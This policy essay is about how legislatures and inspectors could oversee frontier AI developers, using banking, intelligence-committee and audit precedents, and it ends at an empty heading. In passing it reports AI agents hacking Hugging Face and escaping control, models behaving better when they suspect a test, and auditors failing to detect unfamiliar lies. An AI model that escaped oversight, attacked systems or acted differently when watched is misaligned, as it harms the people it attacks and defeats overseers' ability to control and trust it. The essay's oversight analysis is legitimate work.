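If a report costs £100 and the fine is £1 million, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a fine. If the government raises the fine to £10 million, the threshold drops to 1 in 100,000. If the fine keeps rising, eventually even the most ordinary payment exceeds the threshold, and the bank reports everything. Investigators then know no more about which payments to examine than if the bank had reported nothing. The bank also has no reason to spend money on checking its customers, since it will report their payments whatever it finds. Takáts proposed lowering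 the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

In clinical trials, by contrast, sponsors ignored a duty to report results because nobody fined them. A large fine is fairly safe for a precise duty like this one, since it is usually clear whether a trial's results are due. But suspicion is a matter of degree, and when a duty is that vague, a company can protect itself from a fine by sending in everything.

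Making AI developers report incidents could produce useful information or a flood of useless reports. If a law required them to report any sign that a model "may" have evaded control and imposed the EU's maximum fine for missing one, a company that runs millions of agent sessions might forward every automatic alert. Charging a fee for each report would not deter a company that rich. It would be better to define incidents by observable facts and to let officials reject useless reports and grade the rest. Without grades, a legislator who saw only the number of reports could easily mistake a flood of useless ones for openness. Italy's authorities keep data on both the number and the quality of banks' reports, and *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Oversight on Banks' Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used those data to study inspections.

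Software can help officials find inconsistencies in the data they receive. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik report in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* that Brazil's central bank acts on discrepancies its automated system detects, and that banks respond by revealing inconsistencies in the credit risks they had reported. But software can check only the data it is given, so a developer that left an agent's activity out of its logs altogether might escape notice.

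### How MPs obtained a section 166 report

Legislators rarely see what bank inspectors find, but in 2018 the Commons Treasury Committee obtained a full section 166 report. Small businesses had complained for years about the Global Restructuring Group, a division of the Royal Bank of Scotland that was supposed to help customers in financial difficulty. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, commissioned the consultancy Promontory to investigate. Promontory finished in 2016.

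The FCA published summaries but not the report itself, arguing that the law restricted what it could disclose. In February 2018 the committee obtained the report from the FCA and published it, relying on parliamentary privilege. Promontory had found that 92 per cent of the potentially viable businesses it examined had been treated inappropriately in some way.

This is probably the most useful precedent in British banking for MPs who want to oversee AI developers. Experts with legal access had already investigated the bank and understood its files, so the committee didn't have to. It knew the report existed and could ask for it by name. It asked a British regulator, which had much less room to refuse than a company abroad. If AISI had to commission similar reports on frontier developers, MPs could use the same method, though some reports would contain security details that a committee should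 not publish.

### The Pecora hearings

Legislators have occasionally done the inspecting themselves. The most successful example began in 1932, when the US Senate's Banking and Currency Committee started investigating the stock market after the crash of 1929. The investigation achieved little in its first months. In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as its counsel for $255 a month. It mainly wanted him to write its final report, but he persuaded it to hold more hearings.

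The committee could subpoena documents, and Pecora's small team of lawyers and accountants studied them before he questioned anyone. In February he questioned Charles Mitchell, chairman of National City Bank, one of the country's largest. Mitchell admitted that he had sold shares to a relative at a loss and paid no income tax for 1929. The bank's securities company had also sold Peruvian government bonds to the public without mentioning its staff's warnings that Peru was a bad risk. Mitchell resigned within days.

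Pecora then turned to J.P. Morgan & Co., a private partnership that published no accounts and had no government examiners. When the firm resisted some of his demands, the Senate passed a broader resolution to remove doubts about the committee's authority. In May J.P. Morgan Jr. testified, and the public learned that he and his partners had paid no American income tax for 1931 or 1932. The firm also kept a list of influential people, including former president Calvin Coolidge, to whom it had offered shares below the market price.

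Congress passed laws in 1933 that required companies to disclose more when they sold securities, separated ordinary banking from most dealing in securities, and created deposit insurance. The next year it established the Securities and Exchange Commission to regulate the stock market, and Pecora became one of its first members. The hearings helped, but Congress would probably have passed some of these laws anyway, because thousands of banks had failed and Franklin Roosevelt had just won a landslide.

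Pecora's method also had a weakness, because he chose the worst cases he could find. This made for memorable hearings but did not show how common the abuses were. In 1994 the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan compared securities that banks' affiliates had sold in the 1920s with similar ones from independent investment firms, and found that the affiliates' securities had defaulted less often. The evidence against National City was real, but it was a poor basis for concluding that banks in general had sold the public worse securities. Legislators who obtain one developer's most alarming transcripts will also be tempted to generalise from them. Inspectors who choose cases at random, like those in Portugal, can correct for this.

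### The Commission on Banking Standards

Britain's nearest equivalent followed the LIBOR scandal. The Labour opposition wanted a judge to lead an inquiry, but the government thought Parliament could finish one faster. In July 2012 the two Houses set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, with five members from each. Andrew Tyrie, the Conservative who chaired the Treasury Committee, led the commission.

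The commission could send for witnesses and documents like an ordinary committee, but Parliament also let barristers question witnesses on the commission's behalf. It could split into small panels to pursue several subjects at once, and it brought in outside specialists to work with its parliamentary staff. It spent most of a year on banking, whereas the Business Committee spent a total of one hour on four AI companies in October 2026.

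Its most revealing work was on HBOS, a large bank that had needed a rescue in 2008. Former executives blamed the collapse of the financial markets. The commission showed that the bank had also made disastrous loans, with losses including some £25 billion in its corporate division between 2008 and 2011. It held the former chairman and two former chief executives responsible. One of them, Sir James Crosby, offered to give up his knighthood and part of his pension.

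The commission criticised the FSA nearly as harshly. The regulator had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses by 2004, but it did not follow them up properly and was too easily satisfied that HBOS had dealt with them. One reason was that a section 166 report by the accountants PwC that year had been broadly reassuring about the bank's risk management. The commission concluded that the FSA had relied too much on reassurance from third parties whose interests differed from its own. The usefulness of an outside expert's report therefore depends on what the regulator asks and whether it is willing to doubt the answers.

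The commission also found that senior bankers could escape blame by saying they had not known what was happening beneath them. It proposed requiring each bank to record which senior person was responsible for each risk. Parliament included this in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, along with a criminal offence for senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail. Nobody appears to have been convicted of this offence. The act would also have required a senior manager to prove that he had taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in his area, but Parliament reversed that burden of proof in 2016, after the industry objected.

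Even the weaker version of the rule would matter at an AI developer. If it had applied to OpenAI in July 2026, a named executive would have been responsible for controlling the company's agents. The regulator could have asked what she had done to find out about the message board, which some of her staff had already seen.

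## Can legislators use secret information? Evidence from intelligence agencies

Publishing an intelligence agency's files can get an informant killed or alert a target to surveillance, dangers that the Treasury Committee's report on the Royal Bank of Scotland did not pose. Legislatures therefore let a few people see such files in private and restrict what they may repeat. Frontier developers have begun to share information this way. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings on their new models capable of hacking to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

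Defenders of closed access think that people who have seen the secrets can question an agency properly, and that agencies tell more to overseers they trust. Critics reply that the agency chooses what to show, and that a legislator who accepts a briefing can no longer speak freely about the subject.

### Four arrangements

Each chamber of the US Congress has an intelligence committee with staff cleared to read secret files. The law requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", but lets him tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations.

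Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) says that agencies can ask for cuts to the committee's reports but must show what harm publishing each passage would do. If the committee refuses a cut, the head of the agency must argue for it before the committee. The prime minister then decides whether anything else must be removed. Asterisks mark every cut, so readers can at least see where text is missing.

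Norway's EOS Committee takes its name from the Norwegian initials for intelligence, surveillance and security. Parliament elects its seven members, who cannot be sitting legislators or former employees of the agencies. According to the committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), five members have political backgrounds, in different parties, and the other two have legal and technological expertise. The chair works about 30 per cent of full time and the others about 20 per cent, and a permanent staff supports them.

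Belgium's review body, Committee R (officially Committee R/I), has three members whom the lower house of parliament appoints for five years. They can question agency staff under oath and seize documents anywhere, with police help if necessary.

| | United States | Britain | Norway | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Party leaders in each chamber | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Parliament | The lower house |
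| What they may demand | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Information from the agencies, but they cannot summon witnesses | Agency records, premises and testimony | Documents and sworn testimony |
| Who can withhold information | The president, by claiming executive privilege | Ministers | The foreign intelligence service, for a narrow class of secrets | Witnesses may object, but the committee's chair decides |
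| What they may publish | Declassified material; either chamber can vote to publish more | What the prime minister has cleared | Anything the agencies do not classify | Anything that does not harm the agencies' work or their foreign partnerships |

### The Church Committee

For almost thirty years after Congress created the CIA in 1947, a handful of senior legislators oversaw it through occasional private conversations. In 1956 one of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, told the Senate that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that he and his colleagues were reluctant to ask because there were things they would rather not know.

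In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The following month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a select committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The committee, which had eleven members and about 150 staff, interviewed some 800 people and collected 110,000 documents.

The Church Committee found that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as an invitation to kill himself. The CIA had opened more than 200,000 private letters and had been involved in at least eight plots to kill Fidel Castro. Three telegraph companies had secretly given the government copies of international telegrams for thirty years, although no law required them to and their customers did not know.

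The CIA had already collected some of this. In 1973 its director had ordered employees to report anything the agency had done that might be illegal, and the replies filled 693 pages, so the committee began with a list. It also had enough documents to conclude that the agency was broadly under control and that presidents had wanted much of what it did, even though Church, the committee's chairman, had suggested that the CIA might have behaved like a "rogue elephant".

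President Ford asked the senators to keep their report on assassination plots secret. In November 1975 the full Senate debated the report behind closed doors and did not vote to stop them, so they published it that day. A parallel House inquiry under Otis Pike fought the administration more openly over secrecy, and in January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the inquiry's report until the president had cleared it. Somebody leaked it to the journalist Daniel Schorr, and a New York newspaper printed much of it. For years afterwards, the agencies used the leak as an argument against sharing secrets with Congress.

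Congress set up its two permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. In 1978 it required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes.

### The CIA's secret prisons

From 2002 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and subjected some to waterboarding and other harsh methods. It briefed only the leaders of the intelligence committees. Most members of the Senate committee first heard of the programme in September 2006, a few hours before President Bush announced it on television. In April 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, described it to them at a closed hearing.

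That December the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Committee staff examined written records of what the tapes had shown, and in March 2009 the members voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme. The staff spent years reading more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails and memos. They counted 119 prisoners, at least 26 of whom the CIA had held wrongly by its own standards. Their study includes a table comparing Hayden's 2007 statements with the agency's records, which repeatedly contradict them.

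The CIA accepted some of the criticism but maintained that the interrogations had produced valuable intelligence. Republicans on the committee, most of whom had withdrawn their support in 2009, objected that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved. This was a real weakness, though the officers had good reason not to talk during a criminal investigation. Still, the dispute was about what the interrogations had achieved, and few people questioned that the documents were genuine.

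The CIA had insisted that the committee's staff work in a building it rented, on computers it ran, and read only documents its contractors had already checked. In 2010 the staff noticed that about 900 documents they had been able to read had disappeared from the system. They also came across drafts of an internal CIA review that, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, supported some of their findings. When the CIA later learned that they had the drafts, its employees searched the staff's part of the network to find out how the staff had got them.

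Feinstein accused the agency on the Senate floor in March 2014. John Brennan, its director by then, denied that the CIA would hack the Senate. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. A panel he appointed recommended no punishment. An inspector who reads a frontier developer's logs on the developer's own computers would face the same risk, because the company could see what she had searched for.

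The Senate committee then spent eight months negotiating with the White House and the CIA over cuts. In December 2014 it published a summary of about 500 pages. The full study runs to more than 6,700 pages and remains classified. The White House also withheld some 9,400 documents, which the committee never saw. The summary still led Congress to limit government interrogators in 2015 to the methods in the army's manual.

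### The answer that Senator Wyden could not correct

On 12 March 2013 Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, questioned James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing. He asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly."

Wyden knew from classified material that the NSA was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. His staff had sent Clapper's office the question the day before. They asked for a correction afterwards, but Clapper let the answer stand.

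Wyden could probably have contradicted him without going to prison. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. But the Senate can discipline or expel a member who reveals classified information, and Wyden would almost certainly have lost his seat on the committee. He had tried hinting in 2011, when he and Mark Udall, a colleague on the committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act. People who didn't already know about the phone records could make little of the warning.

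Most legislators were in that position. In 2011 the administration wrote a paper for members of Congress describing the programme, but the House intelligence committee did not circulate it before the House voted to renew the law. The committee offered briefings instead, which mainly helped members who knew what to ask.

The public learned about the phone records in June 2013 from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who gave documents to journalists. Clapper then told the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous". Nobody prosecuted him. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

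This is the critics' strongest example. Wyden had accurate knowledge of a programme that many Americans opposed once they heard of it, and for years he could do almost nothing with it. His access did let him ask a question that Clapper could not answer honestly in public, so a false answer was already on the record when Snowden's documents appeared. A senator who learned in a classified briefing how often a developer's agents had escaped could ask a similar question, but she would need a leak to expose a false answer.

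### Why so few members become experts

The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that weak oversight of American intelligence is largely Congress's own fault. Voters rarely reward legislators for overseeing intelligence. Legislators can't tell voters about their best work, and intelligence agencies employ thousands of constituents in few districts, unlike defence contractors. Fire-alarm oversight is also less effective because far fewer interest groups can tell legislators when something is wrong. Zegart and her colleague Julie Quinn compared about twenty years of committee activity and found that the intelligence committees held fewer hearings and handled less legislation than committees on subjects such as banking and defence.

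Congress also made it hard for members to learn on the job. Until 2004, senators could serve on the intelligence committee for only eight years, and the House still has a similar limit for most members. Zegart found that far fewer legislators gained long experience on these committees than on the ones that oversee the armed forces. A member who takes three or four years to understand an agency's budget and technology may have only a few years left to use that knowledge.

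Reading AI agents' transcripts in a secure room would win a legislator no more votes than reading intercepted telegrams. Frontier AI may still attract more attention than intelligence does, since members of both parties already compete to question its executives, but they compete to do so in public hearings.

### What Britain's committee was told, and what it read

In 2005 the ISC reported on how British officers had treated prisoners in Afghanistan, Guantánamo Bay and Iraq. It relied heavily on what the agencies told it, and said that officers had recorded fewer than 15 actual or possible breaches of the rules in more than 2,000 interviews.

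The committee returned to the subject after a 2013 law let it require information from the agencies, which it could previously only request. This time its staff went through about 40,000 original documents. In June 2018 it reported 232 occasions on which British officers had supplied questions to foreign agencies after they knew or suspected that a prisoner was being mistreated, and 198 on which they had received intelligence from such a prisoner. On 13 occasions officers had witnessed the mistreatment. The later inquiry covered more years and a wider range of conduct, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but its findings were still very different from the account the agencies had given in 2005.

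The committee ended the 2018 inquiry early. It wanted to question officers who had been in the field, but Theresa May's government would not allow this on terms the committee could accept. The committee published what it had and said the evidence was incomplete.

The government can also delay a report. The ISC sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia on 17 October 2019. He did not clear it for publication before the December election, and the government then took until July 2020 to set up a new committee, which published the report within days. According to the Institute for Government, the delay was apparently due to the committee's conclusions rather than a need to protect secrets.

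When the ISC asked MI5 for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 Brexit referendum, it initially got six lines of text. Nobody in government had seriously tried to find out whether Russia had interfered. Even a full right of access would not have helped, because the document the committee wanted did not exist. A committee would have the same problem with an AI developer that had never searched its logs for escapes by its models.

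The ISC now says it has sometimes been unable to do its job at all. In 2013 ministers agreed it should have about 15 staff and £1.84 million a year. For 2024/25 the Cabinet Office cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million, although the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff, even though the committee oversees parts of the department. The committee accuses the department of "continued interference" and wants an independent office, which would probably need a change in the law.

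Conditions have improved a little. In December 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament announced in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) that the government had granted it more staff and that recruitment was under way. An MP then asked whether ministers would let the committee summon witnesses and punish intelligence officers who mislead it. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in April 2026 that the 2013 law was designed to give the committee the access it needed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

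The committee also complains that security work has spread to departments outside its remit, such as business and education. Ordinary select committees oversee those departments, but they lack the cleared staff and secure computers to examine secret work. An ordinary select committee also oversees AISI's department, so MPs who wanted to read AISI's classified findings could face the same problem.

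### Norway's overseers search for themselves

Between April 2023 and March 2025, the ISC made one visit to the organisations it oversees, though for more than six months of that period there was no committee because of an election. Norway's EOS Committee carried out 18 inspections in 2025. It spent about 52 million kroner, or nearly £4 million. That is more than twice the British committee's budget, although Norway has less than a tenth of Britain's population.

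Its members and staff can search the agencies' computer systems directly, without the agencies learning what they searched for. An agency can have a protest recorded in the minutes, but it cannot use that protest to refuse access. Employees must testify, and anyone who deliberately obstructs an inspection can go to prison for up to a year.

The committee has used this access to tell parliament how its laws are working. The police security service may secretly bug or search people to prevent a crime, on weaker suspicion than a criminal investigation requires. When the government proposed this power in 2005, it expected the service to use it "to a very limited extent". The EOS Committee read all the Oslo court's rulings on secret bugging and searches in counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases over a recent period. It found that 91 per cent of the requests were for prevention. The lawyers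 whom the court appoints to represent the unsuspecting targets did not object in 84 per cent of cases. The service disagreed with parts of the analysis in a letter, which the committee printed as an appendix. Norwegian legislators could not have got these figures by asking a minister about individual cases.

A case from 2025 shows that it can be hard to say who found a problem. Norway's foreign intelligence service may store data about emails that cross the border, such as who sent them and when, but it may not store their contents in bulk. On 20 December 2024 the committee asked the service how it made sure its system followed this rule. In January the service noticed that the system had been storing subject lines, which both the committee and the service count as content. The service switched off the module responsible, found two more in April, and did not stop the storage completely until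 about September.

The service stressed in a letter attached to the EOS Committee's *Special report on unlawful data storage* (2025) that its own controls had found the fault. They did, but within weeks of a pointed question from people with their own access cards and workstations inside the building. The question may well have prompted the search. The service later deleted the data without counting how many subject lines it had stored, so nobody will ever know the number. The committee reported the breach to parliament in November, and the report is public.

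Norway's EOS Committee has limited powers. Since 1999 parliament has let the foreign intelligence service keep its most sensitive material from the committee, including the identities of informants. The committee also cannot demand ministries' internal documents or order an agency to stop an activity. In 2014 it told the police security service that collecting data on a traveller's flights had no legal basis, but the service went on collecting passengers' data, according to the committee's *Special report to the Storting on PST’s unlawful collection and storage*.

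The committee also doesn't decide what is secret. It found out in 2014 that a listening station was gathering data on Norwegians' calls and messages abroad, but The Intercept (2018) was the first to describe the station's role publicly, using NSA documents. The government also kept the committee's report on Frode Berg secret. Berg was a retired border inspector whom the foreign intelligence service had used as a courier, and Russia imprisoned him for spying. NewsInEnglish.no's *Intelligence agency not so intelligent* describes the suspicion this secrecy caused. A special parliamentary committee read the report only after parliament insisted.

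Belgium's intelligence overseer, Committee R/I, can order an agency to stop using an intrusive method and destroy what it has collected, a power Norway's overseers lack. In 2025 it checked 3,135 uses of special methods and formally took up 12 of them. But in an opinion on reforming the law, Committee R/I (2026) warned that it may have to justify its questions to the agencies it is investigating, which could identify a person who had complained. It wants to be able to use its full powers while it is still preparing an investigation.

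Evidence from Belgium also gives some support to the fear that subpoenas would discourage a developer's engineers from writing things down. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Are parliamentary committees able to ask for government documents?*, a comparison of countries by outside experts, reports that Belgian bodies often respond to formal parliamentary inquiries by not collecting data on sensitive subjects. A law could guard against this by requiring developers to keep records of containment failures.

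### Canada's arbiters

In Britain and Norway, the government or its agencies make the final decision about which secrets legislators may publish. Canada tried giving that decision to retired judges after a long dispute over a laboratory.

In July 2019 security staff escorted two scientists, Xiangguo Qiu and her husband Keding Cheng, out of the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which handles some of the world's most dangerous viruses. A few months earlier the laboratory had sent samples of Ebola and other viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The Canadian government dismissed them both in January 2021 and would not explain why.

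That March a committee of the House of Commons ordered the Public Health Agency of Canada to hand over its documents. The agency supplied them with large parts blacked out. In June the House itself ordered the full versions. When the agency still refused, the House found its president, Iain Stewart, in contempt, and the Speaker reprimanded him in the chamber. No one from outside Parliament had been reprimanded there since 1913. The government went to court to keep the documents secret, but dropped the case when it called an election that August.

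It had offered to show the papers to a security committee of legislators whom the prime minister appoints, much as in Britain. Opposition parties refused the offer because that committee reports to the prime minister, who can have passages removed from its reports.

In late 2022 the parties agreed to use a procedure that Canada had used a decade earlier for documents about prisoners in Afghanistan. Four MPs, one from each of the main parties, would read everything in secret and say which parts the public needed to see. If the government objected, three retired judges, two of them formerly on the Supreme Court, would make a binding decision.

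The government published about 600 pages on 28 February 2024, with most of the previously removed text restored. The documents showed that investigators believed Qiu had hidden her work with Chinese institutions and lied about it when questioned. They also showed that security at the laboratory had been lax. The MPs concluded that the agency had mostly been protecting itself from embarrassment rather than protecting national security.

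This took almost three years, which would be far too slow for an AI incident, but most of the delay came from the argument over who should decide. Once the MPs and judges began work, they needed less than a year. A legislature could avoid most of the wait by naming its arbiters before a dispute arises. Britain has something like this for certain papers. When the Commons ordered the government in February 2026 to release documents about Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador, it gave the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (ISC) a say over cuts on security grounds. In its *Press Notice* (2026), the committee reported that it had examined and approved a proposed cut to one document.

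### Briefings and records

The most useful comparisons are of the same committee at different times. The ISC had similar members and dealt with the same agencies in 2005 and 2018, and the Senate committee heard Hayden only two years before its staff began reviewing the CIA's files. Each committee learned much more from documents that officials had written for one another than from accounts they had prepared for legislators. Scandals may explain part of the difference, since both committees were more suspicious the second time, but suspicion alone would not have given the Senate committee access to the CIA's cables.

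Briefings can be useful. Wyden learned about the phone records because the law obliged the government to tell his committee. Briefings work reasonably well when legislators already know that a programme exists and can insist on hearing about it, but badly for anything the agency would rather not mention or does not itself know about. The briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in April 2026, three months before some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, dealt with what the companies' models could do to other people's computers. It is unclear whether either company discussed how well it controlled its own agents.

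The overseers who found things out also had staff who had time to read and were not controlled by the agency. The Church Committee had 150 staff, whereas the ISC has had nine and has had to depend on a department it oversees to provide them. Norway's overseers also have the advantage of looking before there is a scandal. The Church Committee and the Senate's study both began with a newspaper story, and a developer's secrets may not reach a newspaper in time.

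Even then, whether the public learns what the overseers have found depends on who controls publication, and the legal power to publish is not always enough. The Senate can vote to publish a secret over the president's objection, but it does not appear ever to have done so, even for its own 6,000-page report on the CIA's prisons. The Canadian judges had no party or agency to protect, and they restored most of what the government had cut.

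## What overseers of a frontier developer would need to see

Norway's intelligence overseers can search the agencies' files themselves, but they still have to know what to look for. Knowing that would be harder at a frontier developer, which may run millions of agent sessions and doesn't always know what happened in them. OpenAI was unaware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), even though the evidence was in its own logs.

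### Eight facts and where to find them

The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The table lists the facts an overseer would need for this work, plus two about the company itself. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how quickly things changed in 2026.

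| Fact | Who holds it | How fast it goes out of date | Tool most likely to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in training | Research leaders, and the staff who allocate computing power | Weeks | A duty to give notice of large training runs; inspectors |
| Internal deployment | Many separate teams | Days or weeks | A reporting duty with regular updates; inspectors |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | The company's evaluation team; outside testers such as AISI | One to three months, when a new version arrives | A reporting duty; a written question, if a government body ran the test |
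| Tests of safeguards | The team that builds them; outside testers | Whenever the company changes them or somebody finds a new way round them | An independent audit; inspectors |
| Incidents and near misses | Whoever noticed, or only the logs | The facts last, but records can disappear within days | A reporting duty that inspectors check; a subpoena, once the incident is known |
| Security of model weights | The security team and its contractors | Weeks | Inspectors, or outside testers who try to break in |
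| Staff objections | Individual employees, their managers and the company's lawyers | Months, as people leave and practices change | A hearing with former staff; confidential interviews by inspectors; a subpoena for written objections |
| Spending on safety | Finance staff, and those who allocate computing power | About three months | A reporting duty with a fixed definition; a subpoena |

Written questions to ministers would reveal few of these facts, because government bodies hold almost none of them. Committees are best at uncovering staff objections and past events that left documents behind. They are poorly suited to facts that change every few weeks, because a committee has to hear that the information exists, ask for it and perhaps go to court to get it.

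Internal deployment is probably the hardest fact to establish. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a product on sale produces signals anyone can pick up, such as user complaints and researchers' tests. A model that only employees use produces none, so regulators can't tell which internal systems exist. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular, because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". New York's law will require developers to register with the state, but not to register their internal systems. The FDA had a similar problem when it didn't know how many foreign factories it had to inspect.

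An overseer could begin by requiring a list of those systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests questions to ask about each one, including what tasks the model does, whether it usually works unsupervised for minutes or for days, how many employees can use it, and what share of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews. Another is whether the company has deliberately tried to make a model fool its monitors. These questions are much more specific than anything in California's SB 53, which calls for a summary of the company's risk assessments but doesn't specify its contents.

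Charnock and colleagues would publish only general descriptions and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They accept that publication could do harm. If one company revealed that it had moved a lot of computing power from serving customers to its own research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. A description of its safeguards could also help people, or the models themselves, to evade those safeguards.

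A company has a good deal of freedom in calculating how much it spends on safety. Software that watches an AI agent for mistakes makes the agent both safer and a better product, so a developer could count all of its cost as safety spending, or none. Much of the cost of safety work is computing power, which may not be listed in the accounts as safety spending. To compare companies, a legislature would have to write its own definition, and the figure would still measure effort rather than results.

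### How AI differs from a bank or a drug

Facts about AI models go out of date much faster than facts about medicines or banks. A year after approval, a medicine is still the same molecule, and many of a bank's loans are still on its books after a year. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if inspectors find a dangerous skill in a closed model, the government may have only about half a year to prepare before the skill is freely available.

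Safeguards change quickly too, sometimes for the better. According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules but several hours to find one for a later generation, roughly 40 times as long. An MP who relied on the older result would have badly underestimated the newer model's protection.

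*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Legislators could apply the same idea without technical knowledge by asking, whenever a company cites a test, which version it tested and what it has changed since.

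According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A drug company has to show the FDA its plans before it tests a new drug on people, and nuclear inspectors are at the plant every day. But Kwon and Casper observe that under most AI laws, the main duties begin only at release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the July attack as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A pre-release test would therefore never have been required.

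Internal models also lack the clear versions that products have. Engineers can keep adjusting a model and connecting it to new systems, so it may not be obvious when to test it again. California and New York require periodic summaries about internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither law specifies which changes require a new report between summaries. Under the EU's rules, the developer decides whether a change is "material". Charnock and colleagues propose new benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. The 90-day limit is useful because it doesn't depend on the company's opinion of what counts as major.

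AI models, unlike drugs in a trial, often suspect that they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### What an independent audit needs

How much an auditor can find depends on how much she has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit on this basis.

In a *limited* audit, outsiders spend a few weeks or months querying several versions of a model. They can read its reasoning, switch off some of its safeguards and see a few internal documents. They should notice a dangerous skill that standard tests bring out, but they mostly have to rely on what the company tells them about itself.

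A *moderate* audit takes months. The auditors see samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, minutes of its decisions and information about past incidents. They interview staff in several departments and repeat some of the company's own tests. This should catch companies that are careless or report only their best results, but it would probably miss a training run that a company had deliberately hidden.

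For *high* assurance, auditors would stay for years, with authority to examine any system or decision. *Very high* assurance would add unannounced inspections and logs that nobody could alter without leaving a trace, so that even a company determined to deceive its auditors would probably fail. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that high assurance was at least very difficult and that very high assurance was not yet feasible. They recommended moderate-assurance audits as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

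The outside review of the Hugging Face breach doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the reviewers had some of the access of a moderate audit but a much shorter visit.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out this kind of assessment, so they know the work but also have an interest in more of it being done.

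Their estimates may be too low for a large incident. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing credit on the Hugging Face review alone. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), so the reviewers had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. This let them get through the material, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could properly check.

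Goyal and colleagues compared the benefits of deeper access and more data. They scored each automated auditor by how well it separated honest responses from dishonest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In tests of detecting lies by language models, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals scored 0.90. One with only 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and that same access scored 0.98. So a developer that refused access to its model's internals could make up for most of the loss by handing over many more transcripts.

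That trade did not work when a dishonest developer swapped one response for another. Auditors who saw only the model's final answers scored about 0.5 however much data they had. The size of the auditing program, which is all that "compute" means in the paper, made little difference in either task. The paper doesn't estimate how many chips an auditor would need or what they would cost.

The most worrying result for inspectors is that auditors were much worse at detecting unfamiliar types of lie. Auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new types. Extra data sometimes made them worse. An inspectorate that bought a lie detector because of its high test scores could easily overestimate what it would catch at a real developer.

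Auditors also need to work where the company can't watch them. Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments that stop a developer from observing or influencing the tests, since the developer could otherwise prepare its models for them. The Senate staff who read the CIA's files on the CIA's own computers had no such protection.

Good access can produce results quickly. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic's own staff had missed them, although the company had good reason to look.

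### How many test runs an inspector should read

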